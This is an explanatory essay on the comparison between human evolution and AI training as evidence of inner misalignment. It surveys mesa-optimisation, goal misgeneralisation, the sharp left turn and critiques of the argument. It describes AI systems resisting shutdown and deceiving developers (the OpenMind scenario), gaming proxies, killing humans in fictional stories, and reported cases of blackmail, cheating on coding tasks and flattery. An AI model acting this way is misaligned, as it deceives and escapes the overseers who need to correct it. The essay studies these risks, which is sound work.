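# Are humans a case of inner misalignment? The comparison between evolution and AI training, and the objections to it

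## Learned goals and the comparison with human evolution

In AI safety research, inner misalignment means that a trained AI system pursues a goal different from the one its training rewarded. Researchers who worry about this often point to humans as a case that has already happened. Natural selection shaped people by how well their genes spread, yet hardly anyone tries to spread their genes. People want food, company, sex and sleep, and many use contraception. These researchers argue that since natural selection produced minds with goals other than the one it selected for, AI training could too.

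Some critics of the comparison argue that humans have done rather well by evolution's measure. Others think evolution is too unlike AI training to teach us much about it, or doubt that natural selection ever had a single objective for humans to miss. Most of the vocabulary used in this dispute comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

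### Optimised for something, or optimising for it

Programmers train a modern AI system instead of writing it line by line. They set up a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters, and choose an objective function that scores how well the network does at some task. A learning algorithm then repeatedly changes the parameters to improve the score. The usual algorithm is gradient descent, which calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would improve the score and adjusts it in that direction.

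If this goes well, the network ends up good at its task, but it may or may not aim at anything itself. Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to illustrate the difference. The cap's designer optimised it for holding water by searching through possible tools for one that would work. The cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not itself an optimiser, because nothing inside it compares different ways of keeping water in.

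"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an "optimiser" as a system that searches internally through a set of options (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. Gradient descent counts because it searches through settings of the parameters, and so does a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves. An image classifier generally does not, even if it is very accurate. Because the definition concerns internal structure, a system's performance alone is not enough to determine whether it is an optimiser.

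Suppose that gradient descent, in searching for a network that scores well, finds one that makes plans and chooses among them. There are then two optimisers. The learning algorithm is the *base optimiser*, and it selects among possible networks by the *base objective*, which programmers specify. The network is a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa", from the Greek for "below", is a proposed opposite of "meta"), and it selects among its possible actions by the *mesa-objective*. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever the base optimiser found that led to good scores in training. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network when the algorithm it runs is a search, not to a smaller agent inside it.

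The relation between the two objectives fits in two lines. Write θ for the parameters and π_θ for the policy, meaning the rule by which a network with those parameters turns situations into actions. If the mesa-optimiser is perfectly good at pursuing its own objective, then:

θ* = arg max over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = arg max over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here E is the expected value, and "arg max" is the choice that makes that value highest. The base optimiser scores only the policy, not the objective that produced it, so any two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

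One might wonder why training would produce a searcher at all, when a network full of fixed rules could do the job. Hubinger and colleagues answer with a toy model. Take an environment made up of N different situations, each of which needs its own way of acting. Let P be the total amount of optimising that training can do, and x the amount that the network does for itself once it meets a situation. Building a network capable of x uses up f(x) of the total. Training has to spread the remainder over all N situations, whereas the network can spend the whole of x on the one in front of it. Each situation then receives:

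(P − f(x)) / N + x

In a uniform environment, where N is small, it can be best to put nearly everything into tuning fixed rules. As N grows, the first term shrinks and a larger x becomes the better choice. The model makes many questionable simplifications, as its inventors admit, but it is a reason to expect search in varied environments. They give the example of plants, which get by on simple rules already set by selection, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do on the spot.

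A system also has a *behavioural objective*, which is the objective it appears from the outside to be pursuing. Formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover (a technique that infers from an agent's behaviour which reward that behaviour would be good at earning). Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, but it amounts to "behave like a bottle cap", which is uninformative. A mesa-optimiser's behavioural objective is more informative, because the system picks its actions for how well they serve its mesa-objective.

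### The red doors

An AI system can fail to pursue what its designers want in two ways. *Outer alignment* is agreement between the base objective and what the designers want. A company that wants honest answers from a chatbot but rewards it for pleasing its users has failed at outer alignment. *Inner alignment* is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and it can fail even when the reward is exactly right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can happen together, because designers can specify a goal badly and what the system learns from it can also carry over badly to new situations.

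Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner failure with an agent trained in mazes by reinforcement learning, that is, by trying actions and receiving rewards. The agent gets 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In the training mazes, every door is red and nothing else is. An agent that has learned to head for doors will therefore take the same paths and collect the same rewards in training as one that has learned to head for red things.

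Suppose the agent then faces mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. If it walks to the blue door, it is *robustly aligned*, at least as far as this test goes. If it navigates just as skilfully but ignores the door and stops at a red object, it was only *pseudo-aligned*, meaning its objective agreed with the base objective on the training data but not beyond it. It might also fail by getting lost. The change from red doors to blue ones is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system trained in and those it meets later.

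More varied training mazes would remove the ambiguity here, but this kind of fix may not always be enough. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and there is no other way to light it. The base objective rewards light. One possible mesa-optimiser maximises light and another maximises button presses, and both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward is evidence that light is the goal, since the reward arrives when the lamp turns on rather than when the button is pressed. But the base optimiser selects on behaviour, and the two systems behave identically.

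Redness and button presses are both *proxies*, things that accompanied the rewarded outcome during training and that the learner comes to pursue instead. Some proxies stay harmless until a new option appears. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but if it later gets the chance to scatter the dust back over the floor, it will do so to have more dusty floor to sweep.

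### Goal misgeneralisation

All of this depends on knowing what goes on inside a network, which hardly anyone could find out in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that there was no general, precise definition of an optimiser and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) avoids this difficulty by defining the failure in terms of behaviour.

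They call a system *capable* of a task in some setting if it could learn to do the task well there with little extra tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* of performing a task if, without any further tuning, it can be viewed as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new setting still has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want to reach one.

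Shah and colleagues give a small example in which Alice teaches an assistant to book her flights by letting it see which ones she chooses. The assistant models her choices with three weights, one each for the cost of a flight, the number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In one training case she takes a non-stop night flight costing 7 units. Her own weights give it a score of −10, compared with −12 for a cheaper night flight with one stop and −13 for a more expensive daytime flight with one stop. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 also rank her choice first, with scores of 9, 1 and 3 for the same three flights, and they fit the other training case just as well. An assistant that learns these weights matches all of Alice's choices in training, but when every flight on offer is non-stop, it will pick an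 expensive night flight over a cheap daytime one.

Goal misgeneralisation and mesa-optimisation overlap, but either can occur without the other. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimisation as the type of goal misgeneralisation in which the learned system runs a search with an explicit objective. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a mesa-optimiser can be robustly aligned, in which case nothing has misgeneralised. Both occur when a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimiser meets a situation where its objective and the base objective diverge, and competently pursues its own. A system can also misgeneralise without any search, by pursuing the wrong goal out of habit. Shah and colleagues also use "inner misalignment" more loosely than Hubinger and colleagues do, for any gap between the objective the designers used and the one the system's behaviour reveals.

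In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with *capability misgeneralisation*, in which a system acts incompetently in unfamiliar surroundings. The two failures also need different remedies. If a system plans using a learned model of how the world works and a learned model of what is rewarding, improving its model of the world should reduce incompetence. But if its model of reward is wrong, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the system plans better towards the wrong goal. Experiments have since produced goal misgeneralisation in several kinds of trained AI system, so the idea is not purely hypothetical.

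### The passage on humans

Applying these terms to people requires a base objective for evolution. The usual candidate is *inclusive genetic fitness*, an organism's contribution to the spread of its genes through its own offspring and its effects on relatives, who carry some of the same gene variants. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, gives the example of a sister, who is one-half related to you because any variant in your genome has a 50% chance of being in hers. Relatedness here depends on variation within the species, so chimpanzees do not count as kin even though humans share most of their genes with them. A child is also one-half related to its parent, and a niece is one-quarter related to her aunt. So a woman who helps her sister raise two children who would not otherwise have existed has done about as much for her own gene variants as if she had borne one more child herself.

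Hubinger and colleagues write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for their inclusive genetic fitness in some environment. Most organisms are not trying to achieve anything and only carry out rules that selection has already filtered. Human brains also run goal-directed searches, which lets people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. But people tend not to explicitly value how common their gene variants are in the population, so when they do something new in pursuit of their own objectives, they can do very badly by evolution's objective. One possible example is deciding not to have children. In this comparison, evolution is the base optimiser and brains are the mesa-optimisers. Outer alignment has no counterpart, because evolution had no designer whose wishes fitness could fail to capture.

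They later suggest why human objectives might have developed as they did. Food, resources, community and mating are fairly easy to pursue directly, and in ancestral conditions they were correlated with survival and reproduction. A creature that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out from scratch why each of these things was worth having. For example, a child of that species would avoid stubbing its toe only after realising that an injury might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

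*Risks from Learned Optimization* qualifies its passage on humans in a footnote, acknowledging that the situation with evolution is more complicated than the text suggests and that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". It offers the comparison as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" that explains the key concepts, and leaves the more careful arguments for later. An analogy can help readers grasp an idea even if many of its details are wrong, but an existence proof has to be true of humans, at least in the respects that matter, because it claims that a selecting process has at least once produced a searcher with a different objective. Even then, one case is little evidence of how often this happens. Later writers have often used the comparison to support stronger claims than the footnote allows.

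### Where the comparison came from

The biological half of the idea is older than the worry about AI. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation-executor acts on evolved drives and rules, not on a calculation of its fitness. Their reason, given in the longer quotation in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that natural selection cannot tailor an individual organism's behaviour to a particular situation. It can only preserve mechanisms that worked for ancestors. Behavioural ecologists, who study how closely behaviour tracks reproductive success, have disputed how far this applies to people.

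Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the phrase to taste in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat steered people to the scarcest and most important foods. Taste buds have stayed the same while the environment has changed, so people now eat ice cream that does them no good. Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a toaster, which does not redesign itself to fit a whole loaf because it does not contain its designer's intelligence.

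*Thou Art Godshatter*, which followed two days later, asks why selection did not produce creatures that care only about inclusive fitness. Yudkowsky's answer is partly that no creature could have used such a goal. The concept is less than a century old, and a creature that tried to maximise fitness without knowing what causes reproductive success would fail. He also argues that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead, and that when some became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards that already existed. Evolution's single criterion had "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". Neither essay is about AI, and Yudkowsky is mostly pleased with the outcome, since he would not want to live among fitness-maximisers.

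The idea reached machine learning through another term, "optimization daemon", which Hubinger and colleagues trace to a page by Yudkowsky on the website Arbital. They replaced it with "mesa-optimiser" because, they explain, the older term had come out of discussions about humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. The human case is therefore not independent support for the theory. The concept came partly from thinking about people, so we should expect them to fit it well.

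The comparison has since become part of ordinary teaching. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes from a mathematics department in London, Hanada (2026) explains mesa-optimisers to third- and fourth-year students and introduces humans as "a famous example". Evolution "optimized" people for leaving more offspring, Hanada writes, but people act on objectives such as pleasure, love and curiosity, which no longer lead to more offspring now that there is contraception. Hanada also writes that the taste for sweet food once helped people find scarce nutrition but now makes them overweight. The notes are decent evidence of what has become common knowledge, because Hanada claims no originality for them. Hanada puts "optimized" in quotation marks, but leaves out the warning in the 2019 footnote and refers to offspring instead of inclusive fitness.

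### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

People use the human case to make two different comparisons with AI training, and an argument about one often turns into an argument about the other.

In the evolutionary comparison, natural selection is the base optimiser. It works on genes over many generations, and its criterion is inclusive genetic fitness. It produces a newborn with a certain kind of brain and drives such as hunger and fear of heights, with lust developing some years later. People point to a mismatch between these drives and fitness, and contraception is the standard example.

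The other comparison is with *within-lifetime learning*, the changes that experience and reward make to a brain between birth and death. Here the brain's reward system takes the place of the base optimiser. Its criterion is whatever the brain registers as rewarding, such as sweetness, warmth or other people's approval, and the result is one person's habits and values. A girl who practises the piano because her parents praise her may end up playing for hours when nobody is home to hear her. If she does, what she now cares about differs from what was rewarded, and this difference does not directly involve fitness.

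In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky already separates evolution from the learning that happens within an organism's lifetime. Genes build a brain that produces a reward signal for eating fatty food, and the organism has to learn for itself which prey is tastiest. The reward signals are useful because they are distantly connected to reproduction and closely connected to what the animal has just done. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an everyday example in which evolution supplied the author's hunger and he worked out for himself that there was Swiss cheese in the fridge.

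The 2019 passage calls the brain a mesa-optimiser and refers to "the objective function stored in the human brain", without distinguishing what was present at birth from what the person learned afterwards. This does little harm in an introduction to the concept, but it matters more when someone draws a lesson from the passage. Contraception is evidence that inherited drives can diverge from fitness, but a person who uses it may still be pursuing exactly what their own reward system taught them to pursue.

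## The case that humans are an inner-misaligned learner

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued from the human case more than anyone else. Soares is president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and both think that AI much smarter than humans will almost certainly kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons for thinking so. In point 16, he argues that even very hard training on an exact objective does not create a system that represents that objective and keeps pursuing it in new surroundings. His evidence is that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, and he calls them "the only case we know about". Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* applies the idea to sudden growth in an AI's abilities. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a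 chapter on it, "You Don't Get What You Train For".

### The argument in seven steps

Yudkowsky and Soares do not list their premises one by one, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. For a very long time, natural selection filtered our ancestors by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The minds that came out of this pursue other things, even now that they understand genes and could aim at fitness if they wanted to.

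So selecting for an objective need not produce a mind that pursues it.

3. A selecting process acts on behaviour. Many goals lead to equally good behaviour in training, and the process tends to hit on a bundle of proxies before it hits on the objective itself.
4. Gradient descent is like natural selection in these respects.

So AI training will, by default, produce a mind that pursues something other than its training objective.

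5. As a mind becomes more able, it gains options that never came up in training, and some of these satisfy its proxies without serving the objective.
6. The world corrects an able mind's false beliefs, but it does not correct its goals.
7. AI systems will become powerful enough that their goals settle what happens to everyone else.

So the gap between the objective and what the AI pursues will widen as its abilities grow, until the result is catastrophic.

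The claim that selection *need not* pass on its objective is modest. One real example is enough to establish it, so it requires only premises 1 and 2. Some critics reject premise 1 because they doubt that evolution has an objective. Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything, but he does not think this improves the situation. He has defended premise 2, which is a claim about people, at some length.

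### Three offers

Soares reports a lot of pushback when he says that humans do not maximise their fitness, since most people care about children and many care about having them. He replies with a series of hypothetical offers.

Soares imagines someone offering to remove your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art because it is an inefficient way to spread your genes. It was useful to your ancestors because it led them to settle in safe places with plenty of food. A replacement module would do the same job by calculating further ahead than the old instinct could. Soares would refuse. You might argue that a person with no feeling for art would have trouble attracting a partner, so he adds that the operation would also make you more desirable, by exactly enough to cancel this out. A creature that cared only about fitness should then accept.

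A person's reason for refusing is better evidence than the refusal itself, since anyone might distrust a stranger who offers brain surgery. Soares asks people to check whether their objections have anything to do with how many children, nieces and nephews they expect to have. If not, they want the enjoyment for its own sake, even though it exists because it once increased fitness.

Love for one's children is a harder case than art because it is much closer to reproduction. Soares asks whether you care that your children have genomes, and whether you would protest that almost everything of value was about to be lost if they were going to move from flesh to silicon. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in all of a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The patient becomes immune to every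 illness and lives longer in good health, with no change of personality. The treatment would be disastrous for fitness, but they expect many parents to be thrilled, some to hold out at first, and nearly everyone to accept it once it is cheap and reliable.

This case seems to me the most telling, because it separates fitness from the human motive that most resembles it, but it is still a guess about how people would react. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a handful of people may really care about their genes, though they suspect that some of them mainly enjoy beating the competition and would compete just as hard over children without DNA.

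In the last offer, someone will kill you and use your atoms to build an entity that promotes the inclusive fitness of your particular genes as well as those atoms can. Soares asks whether this sounds like the best offer anyone could make you, or abhorrent. He would eagerly accept a different version, in which the replacement pursued what he himself would want if he knew more and had thought it through, partly because he would expect such an entity to bring him back before long. His answer therefore depends on the replacement's goal, and he would not give up his life for inclusive fitness.

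He concedes that probably no psychologically small change to a human being would greatly increase that person's fitness, because evolution would already have found it. Human drives may therefore serve fitness about as well as drives of that general kind can. But the three offers concern what people want, and drives can serve fitness well without people wanting fitness, just as a thermostat can be very well adjusted without caring about the temperature. The concession may also be too generous under modern conditions, in which an otherwise ordinary person who badly wanted eight children could leave many more descendants than their neighbours.

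People's behaviour fits with this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the same supplement that people compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks. The banks pay donors, whereas fitness-maximisers would pay the banks. Most tyrants had the power to father thousands of children and never tried. This doesn't show that people are indifferent to having families, and the argument doesn't need them to be, because people can care about their children without maximising fitness.

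### Why it might happen again

Yudkowsky and Soares can conclude that AI training will *by default* produce a mind with a goal other than the one it was trained for only if they have a reason to think the human outcome was typical, and if AI training shares whatever made it typical.

Part of their reason is the order in which a search finds solutions. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky claims that the first solutions a limited search finds that do well on the outer objective will not have adopted that objective. In the human case, *Thou Art Godshatter* argued that no early creature could have used fitness as a goal, so selection had to work through simpler motives. Soares adds that when the descendants of apes became able to reason about genes, this ability did not replace hunger and lust.

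AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes a parallel problem for developers, who cannot put a desire to help people directly into a network and so have to train on something external, such as whether people approve of its answers. This training can reinforce any drive that leads the network to win approval, just as evolution could have favored any drive that led early humans to energy-rich food.

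Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that gradient descent is a different process, perhaps because less information gets lost between the objective and the mind it shapes. He thinks people who say this are relying on cases in which no outer process produced a general intelligence, while giving little weight to the one case that did. But if only that case counts, he has a sample of one, and any difference between evolution and gradient descent could change the outcome. His argument then depends mostly on the theoretical reasons in premise 3, which would be just as strong or weak if humans had never existed.

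### Sucralose and a chatbot called Mink

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that nobody will be able to predict what an AI ends up wanting. They call the obstacles "complications", meaning indirect or unexpected links between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind prefers.

Food is their main example. A taste for sugar once led people to energy-rich food, but it has since led them to invent sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. Ice cream is an old example of Yudkowsky's, and Soares notes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that people like it frozen but not melted, though the nutrients are the same. You could know exactly what evolution selected for and still fail to predict that. The book also gives the example of the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and makes it harder for the bird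 to escape. Someone who knew only that selection favours survival and reproduction would be unlikely to predict such a tail.

In the book's fictional version, a company called Galvanic trains a chatbot named Mink to keep its users chatting. In the story with no complications, Mink wants exactly that. Once it is superintelligent, it keeps people in cages and makes them chat all day and say how delighted they are. With one minor complication, Mink prefers artificial conversation partners to real ones, so it kills all the humans and talks to AIs it has built. With a somewhat larger one, strange strings of text set off whatever in Mink responds to a good chat more strongly than any real conversation does, much as opioids affect people. With a big complication, Mink prefers angry partners to happy ones, for no reason anyone could have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the first story far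 too simple to be realistic.

The first story is also a failure of outer rather than inner alignment, since Mink wants exactly what Galvanic rewarded. In a passage that several critics quote, the book separates three places where a plan can go wrong: what the AI actually gets trained to do, which preferences it then develops, and how it satisfies them once it has more power. Galvanic's choice of objective is an example of the first, a taste for angry partners and the human taste for sugar are examples of the second, and inventing sucralose is an example of the third.

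The stories illustrate what a complication is, but they are fiction and cannot show how large the complications will be in practice. The human examples are more mixed than the book suggests. Sucralose would have been hard to predict from the rule "spread your genes", but much easier to predict from the fact that our ancestors ate ripe fruit and could taste sweetness. So the human record is good evidence that knowing the objective is not enough to predict the outcome, but weaker evidence that someone who also knew the training environment and the learner would still be unable to predict it.

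### The sharp left turn

An AI whose goals differ slightly from what its developers intended might still be useful and harmless. The difference would have to grow to cause a catastrophe. Soares thinks it will grow suddenly, in what he calls a *sharp left turn*, when an AI's abilities extend to many new domains but its alignment does not.

Soares illustrates this with an invented team called OpenMind. They train an AI in many video games and simulations, and it learns to pursue goals that they describe in English. To teach it to accept being shut down, they train it to let certain characters in the games remove it. It also stops strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and gives good answers to moral questions. The team decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes able to master fields like physics and bioengineering. What it learned about avoiding wishful thinking still works in its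 new surroundings, but it is no longer willing to be shut down, and it starts deceiving the team when that is useful.

Soares argues that skills would survive where the intended goal would not. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, because those lessons have a simple common structure, rather like arithmetic. He pictures this as a well that systems slide into. No comparable well draws a system's goal towards what the developers want, because the goal is a "free parameter": a system can be excellent at getting things done whatever it is trying to do. Yudkowsky argues similarly that reality "hits back" when a false belief leads to failed predictions, but that nothing corrects a goal that fits the training objective in every case so far and departs from it elsewhere. A willingness to be shut down is even less likely to survive, because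 staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

The human case supports premise 6 as well as illustrating it. Intelligent people often want more accurate beliefs, but hardly any want to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation about their genes. Intelligence seems to have improved their beliefs without changing their enjoyment of food. Soares uses the same observation to explain why good behaviour in current AI systems doesn't impress him. Chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that gives us no reason to think that chimps with enhanced intelligence would be more willing than similarly enhanced squirrels to give up hunger for the sake of fitness.

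Yudkowsky also draws a lesson from the timing, in his point 15. By his rough reckoning, farming came about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and it did not break our alignment with fitness. Contraception and much other technology came later, in a burst that was very fast compared with natural selection, while people also became more self-reflective and culture shaped them more. Many things that had kept human behaviour in line with fitness failed at about the same time, so an observer of the first 40,000 years would have had little warning.

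Some people defend the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how far future AIs will act on their own and how far people will supervise them. Natural selection involved no such supervision. Soares himself grants that humans have a better chance than selection had, because they can foresee these difficulties and adjust the training, but he does not think current proposals make good use of this advantage. The philosopher William MacAskill has listed other differences between natural selection and AI training.

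Even if the gap widens for AI as it did for humans, the human case contains no catastrophe, since nobody's wishes went unmet when people started using condoms. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need separate arguments for catastrophe. They argue that a superintelligent AI could defeat humanity and wouldn't need to hate anyone to do it. People destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, and most of them bear orangutans no ill will. They also argue that engineers have to align such a system before it becomes dangerous, with no second attempt if they fail. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that there is a long stretch between a powerless agent and one that can take over the world. They place Microsoft in that stretch because it would be hard to shut off but could not wipe out humanity. If AIs spend years in that middle range,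 developers can find faults and fix them, though human evolution doesn't settle whether they will.

Yudkowsky and Soares think things would go badly even if an AI cared about people a little, as people care a little about things close to fitness. Whenever technology has let people have more of what they like without the part that served their genes, people have used it that way. They expect that an AI that cared about friendliness in the same way would eventually invent something that is to friendliness what birth control is to reproduction. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that caring about us "in the right way is a narrow target".

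A more optimistic reply is that AIs will share the pressures that made humans kind and honest. On this view, an AI of limited size has to break its goals into smaller ones, which might resemble ours, and it will live among other intelligent beings who treat it better if they can understand and trust it. Soares calls this wishful thinking about where human kindness came from. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to the book, love and friendship depended on features of our evolution that gradient descent lacks, such as life in hunter-gatherer groups where people had to find mates and both cooperate and compete.

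Yudkowsky and Soares use a similarity between evolution and AI training to argue that goals will drift, and a difference between them to argue that kindness won't appear. The two arguments are consistent, since two processes can both produce proxies without producing the same ones. But the comparison alone cannot support the pessimistic conclusion, because someone who took it at face value might expect AIs to turn out about as kind as people.

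### Whether the human case adds anything

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who accepts the general worry that training does not determine a system's goals, has asked whether the fact that humans care about things besides their genes gives us any additional reason for concern. People who already share the worry don't need the human example, and those who doubt it might reasonably ask what the example shows about AI.

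Garfinkel thinks the human case may even be a reason to worry less about AI. If humans did care only about maximising their fitness, he writes, that would probably be a reason to worry more about how AI systems will generalise. He doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that it would be an alarming precedent if a rough process of selection had produced a species that pursued a single goal without limit. Actual humans have many moderate desires that partly check one another.

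Garfinkel suggests looking at how particular human motives have carried over to modern life, and takes killing as his example. Our ancestors were often killed or shunned for random violence, but they sometimes benefited from it. On high-end estimates, the average ancestor may have killed about a quarter of a person. As a result, most people today have a strong aversion to murder and will give up a lot to avoid committing one. But people can overcome this aversion when the incentives are strong enough, and a small minority hardly have it. It also weakens when the method is unfamiliar, so killing with a drone is easier than killing with a rock. Garfinkel gives the human record a B minus as evidence about whether we could train AIs not to murder by rewarding peaceful behaviour.

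Someone who replied to Garfinkel agreed with some of this. They argued that selection only requires certain behaviour in certain situations. If you train a system to answer truthfully where you can check the answers, you might get a truthful system, or one that lies whenever you can't check. Similarly, in the ancestral environment, a creature that maximised its fitness might have done just as well as one that maximised sex between fertile partners. The replier thought that once you see this, the evolution example "doesn't really matter any more" and is not much evidence of anything. It might still be useful against people who assume that training will find the intended goal because that goal is the simplest one. The replier also found the murder example only slightly reassuring, less so than Garfinkel did, because AIs will not grow up in situations like those of our ancestors.

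I think Garfinkel's objection largely succeeds against the claim that misalignment will happen by default. That claim depends on which of the many goals that fit its training a learner tends to pick up, and humans are a single result from a very different learner. The objection does much less damage to the claim that selection need not pass on its objective, because humans are an example of that happening.

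### Changed descendants

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that minds drift from what shaped them but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument proves far too much. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review of their 2025 book, he sums up their reasoning as follows. Even if we know how selection or training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want later, in other circumstances. We therefore can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. States of mind that contain joy or anything else of value are also rare, so future AIs probably won't have them.

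Hanson points out that this argument isn't specific to AI. Our descendants will also change through selection and what their cultures teach them. We could divide them into a small group, "us", and a much larger group, "them". We can't predict what the larger group will want, so by the same reasoning we should expect it to kill the smaller one, and should stop it from ever existing. Hardly anyone accepts this about their great-grandchildren, so Hanson concludes that the reasoning is flawed.

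When Hanson raised this, people replied that AIs will change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. He doubts both, because culture already changes values quickly and makes people quite pliable. He also doesn't see why the absolute speed of change should matter, rather than its speed relative to how fast the creatures involved live and act. He thinks that joy may be common, that we may be able to infer something about later wants from earlier training, and that people may go on influencing AIs for a long time by rewarding some behaviours and not others.

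A commenter on the review answered with a comparison to car engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will wreck it, but knowledgeable engineers can change the design and keep it working. In the same way, beings who value fun can deliberately make others who value it.

This answers the charge that the argument condemns all change, but AI developers are not making random changes either. They test their systems and alter the training when they dislike the results, so the question becomes whether they understand enough to count as engineers. The commenter's view also implies that we should worry about the values of future humans, since nobody is designing those. I think the reply about pliability is better. Children inherit human brains with human drives, so even after a great deal of cultural change they start from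 much the same place as their parents, while an AI need not. On that reply, though, the danger comes more from how different AIs are from us than from the fact that minds drift from what they were selected for.

### What would count against it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work at the AI company Mechanize and wrote their essay in reply to critics who say its work will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable theory. The book's chapter on training contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about Mink but, by their account, effectively no research on real AI systems. They want a theory that predicts something about current AI systems, though they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They argue that a theory that applies only to future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable".

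Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence online, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They write that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with odder drives that usually coincide with helpfulness will act the same in ordinary cases, so one has to look at unusual ones. Their examples include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, an earlier Claude model regularly cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

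Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They also say that such behaviour is rare. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AIs have *alien* drives. It is less effective against the claim that AIs pursue something other than what their developers trained for, because an AI with a human vice that nobody meant to reward would still be doing that. As one commenter on the essay noted, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be dangerous without being alien.

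The two sides also disagree about how much to infer from good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares discount an AI's friendliness because its developers trained it "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". Barnett and colleagues answer that you could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but you wouldn't take that seriously without specific evidence. The example leaves out that we trust the coworker partly because we have long experience of other people and why they bake. The two sides dispute whether similar trust in an AI is reasonable.

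Other readers defended the book by arguing that structural arguments can be sound without experiments, particularly if the behaviour in question won't appear until systems are very capable. That seems fair, but such an argument still depends on its premises, and premises 3 to 6 are claims about how learning systems behave. Researchers can test at least some of them on existing systems.

Soares had raised the problem himself, years before Barnett and colleagues did. He said in advance that he would not be reassured if language models answered moral questions as well as they answered other questions. He also admitted that his view has an "inconvenient property", which is that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already in. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change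 his mind, and that seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might too. He did not say which thresholds, and expected to recognise them when he saw them, so it is hard for anyone else to tell when his prediction has failed.

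## The case that humans still succeed by evolution's measure

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans have clearly not drifted away from what natural selection shaped them for, while Yudkowsky and Soares think they clearly have. There are about eight billion humans, and Cannell believes they are probably the most successful mammal species ever. He scores a species by how many copies of its genes exist, with a typical great ape species set at 1. Humans score more than 10,000 on this scale, which implies that his typical ape species has fewer than 800,000 members.

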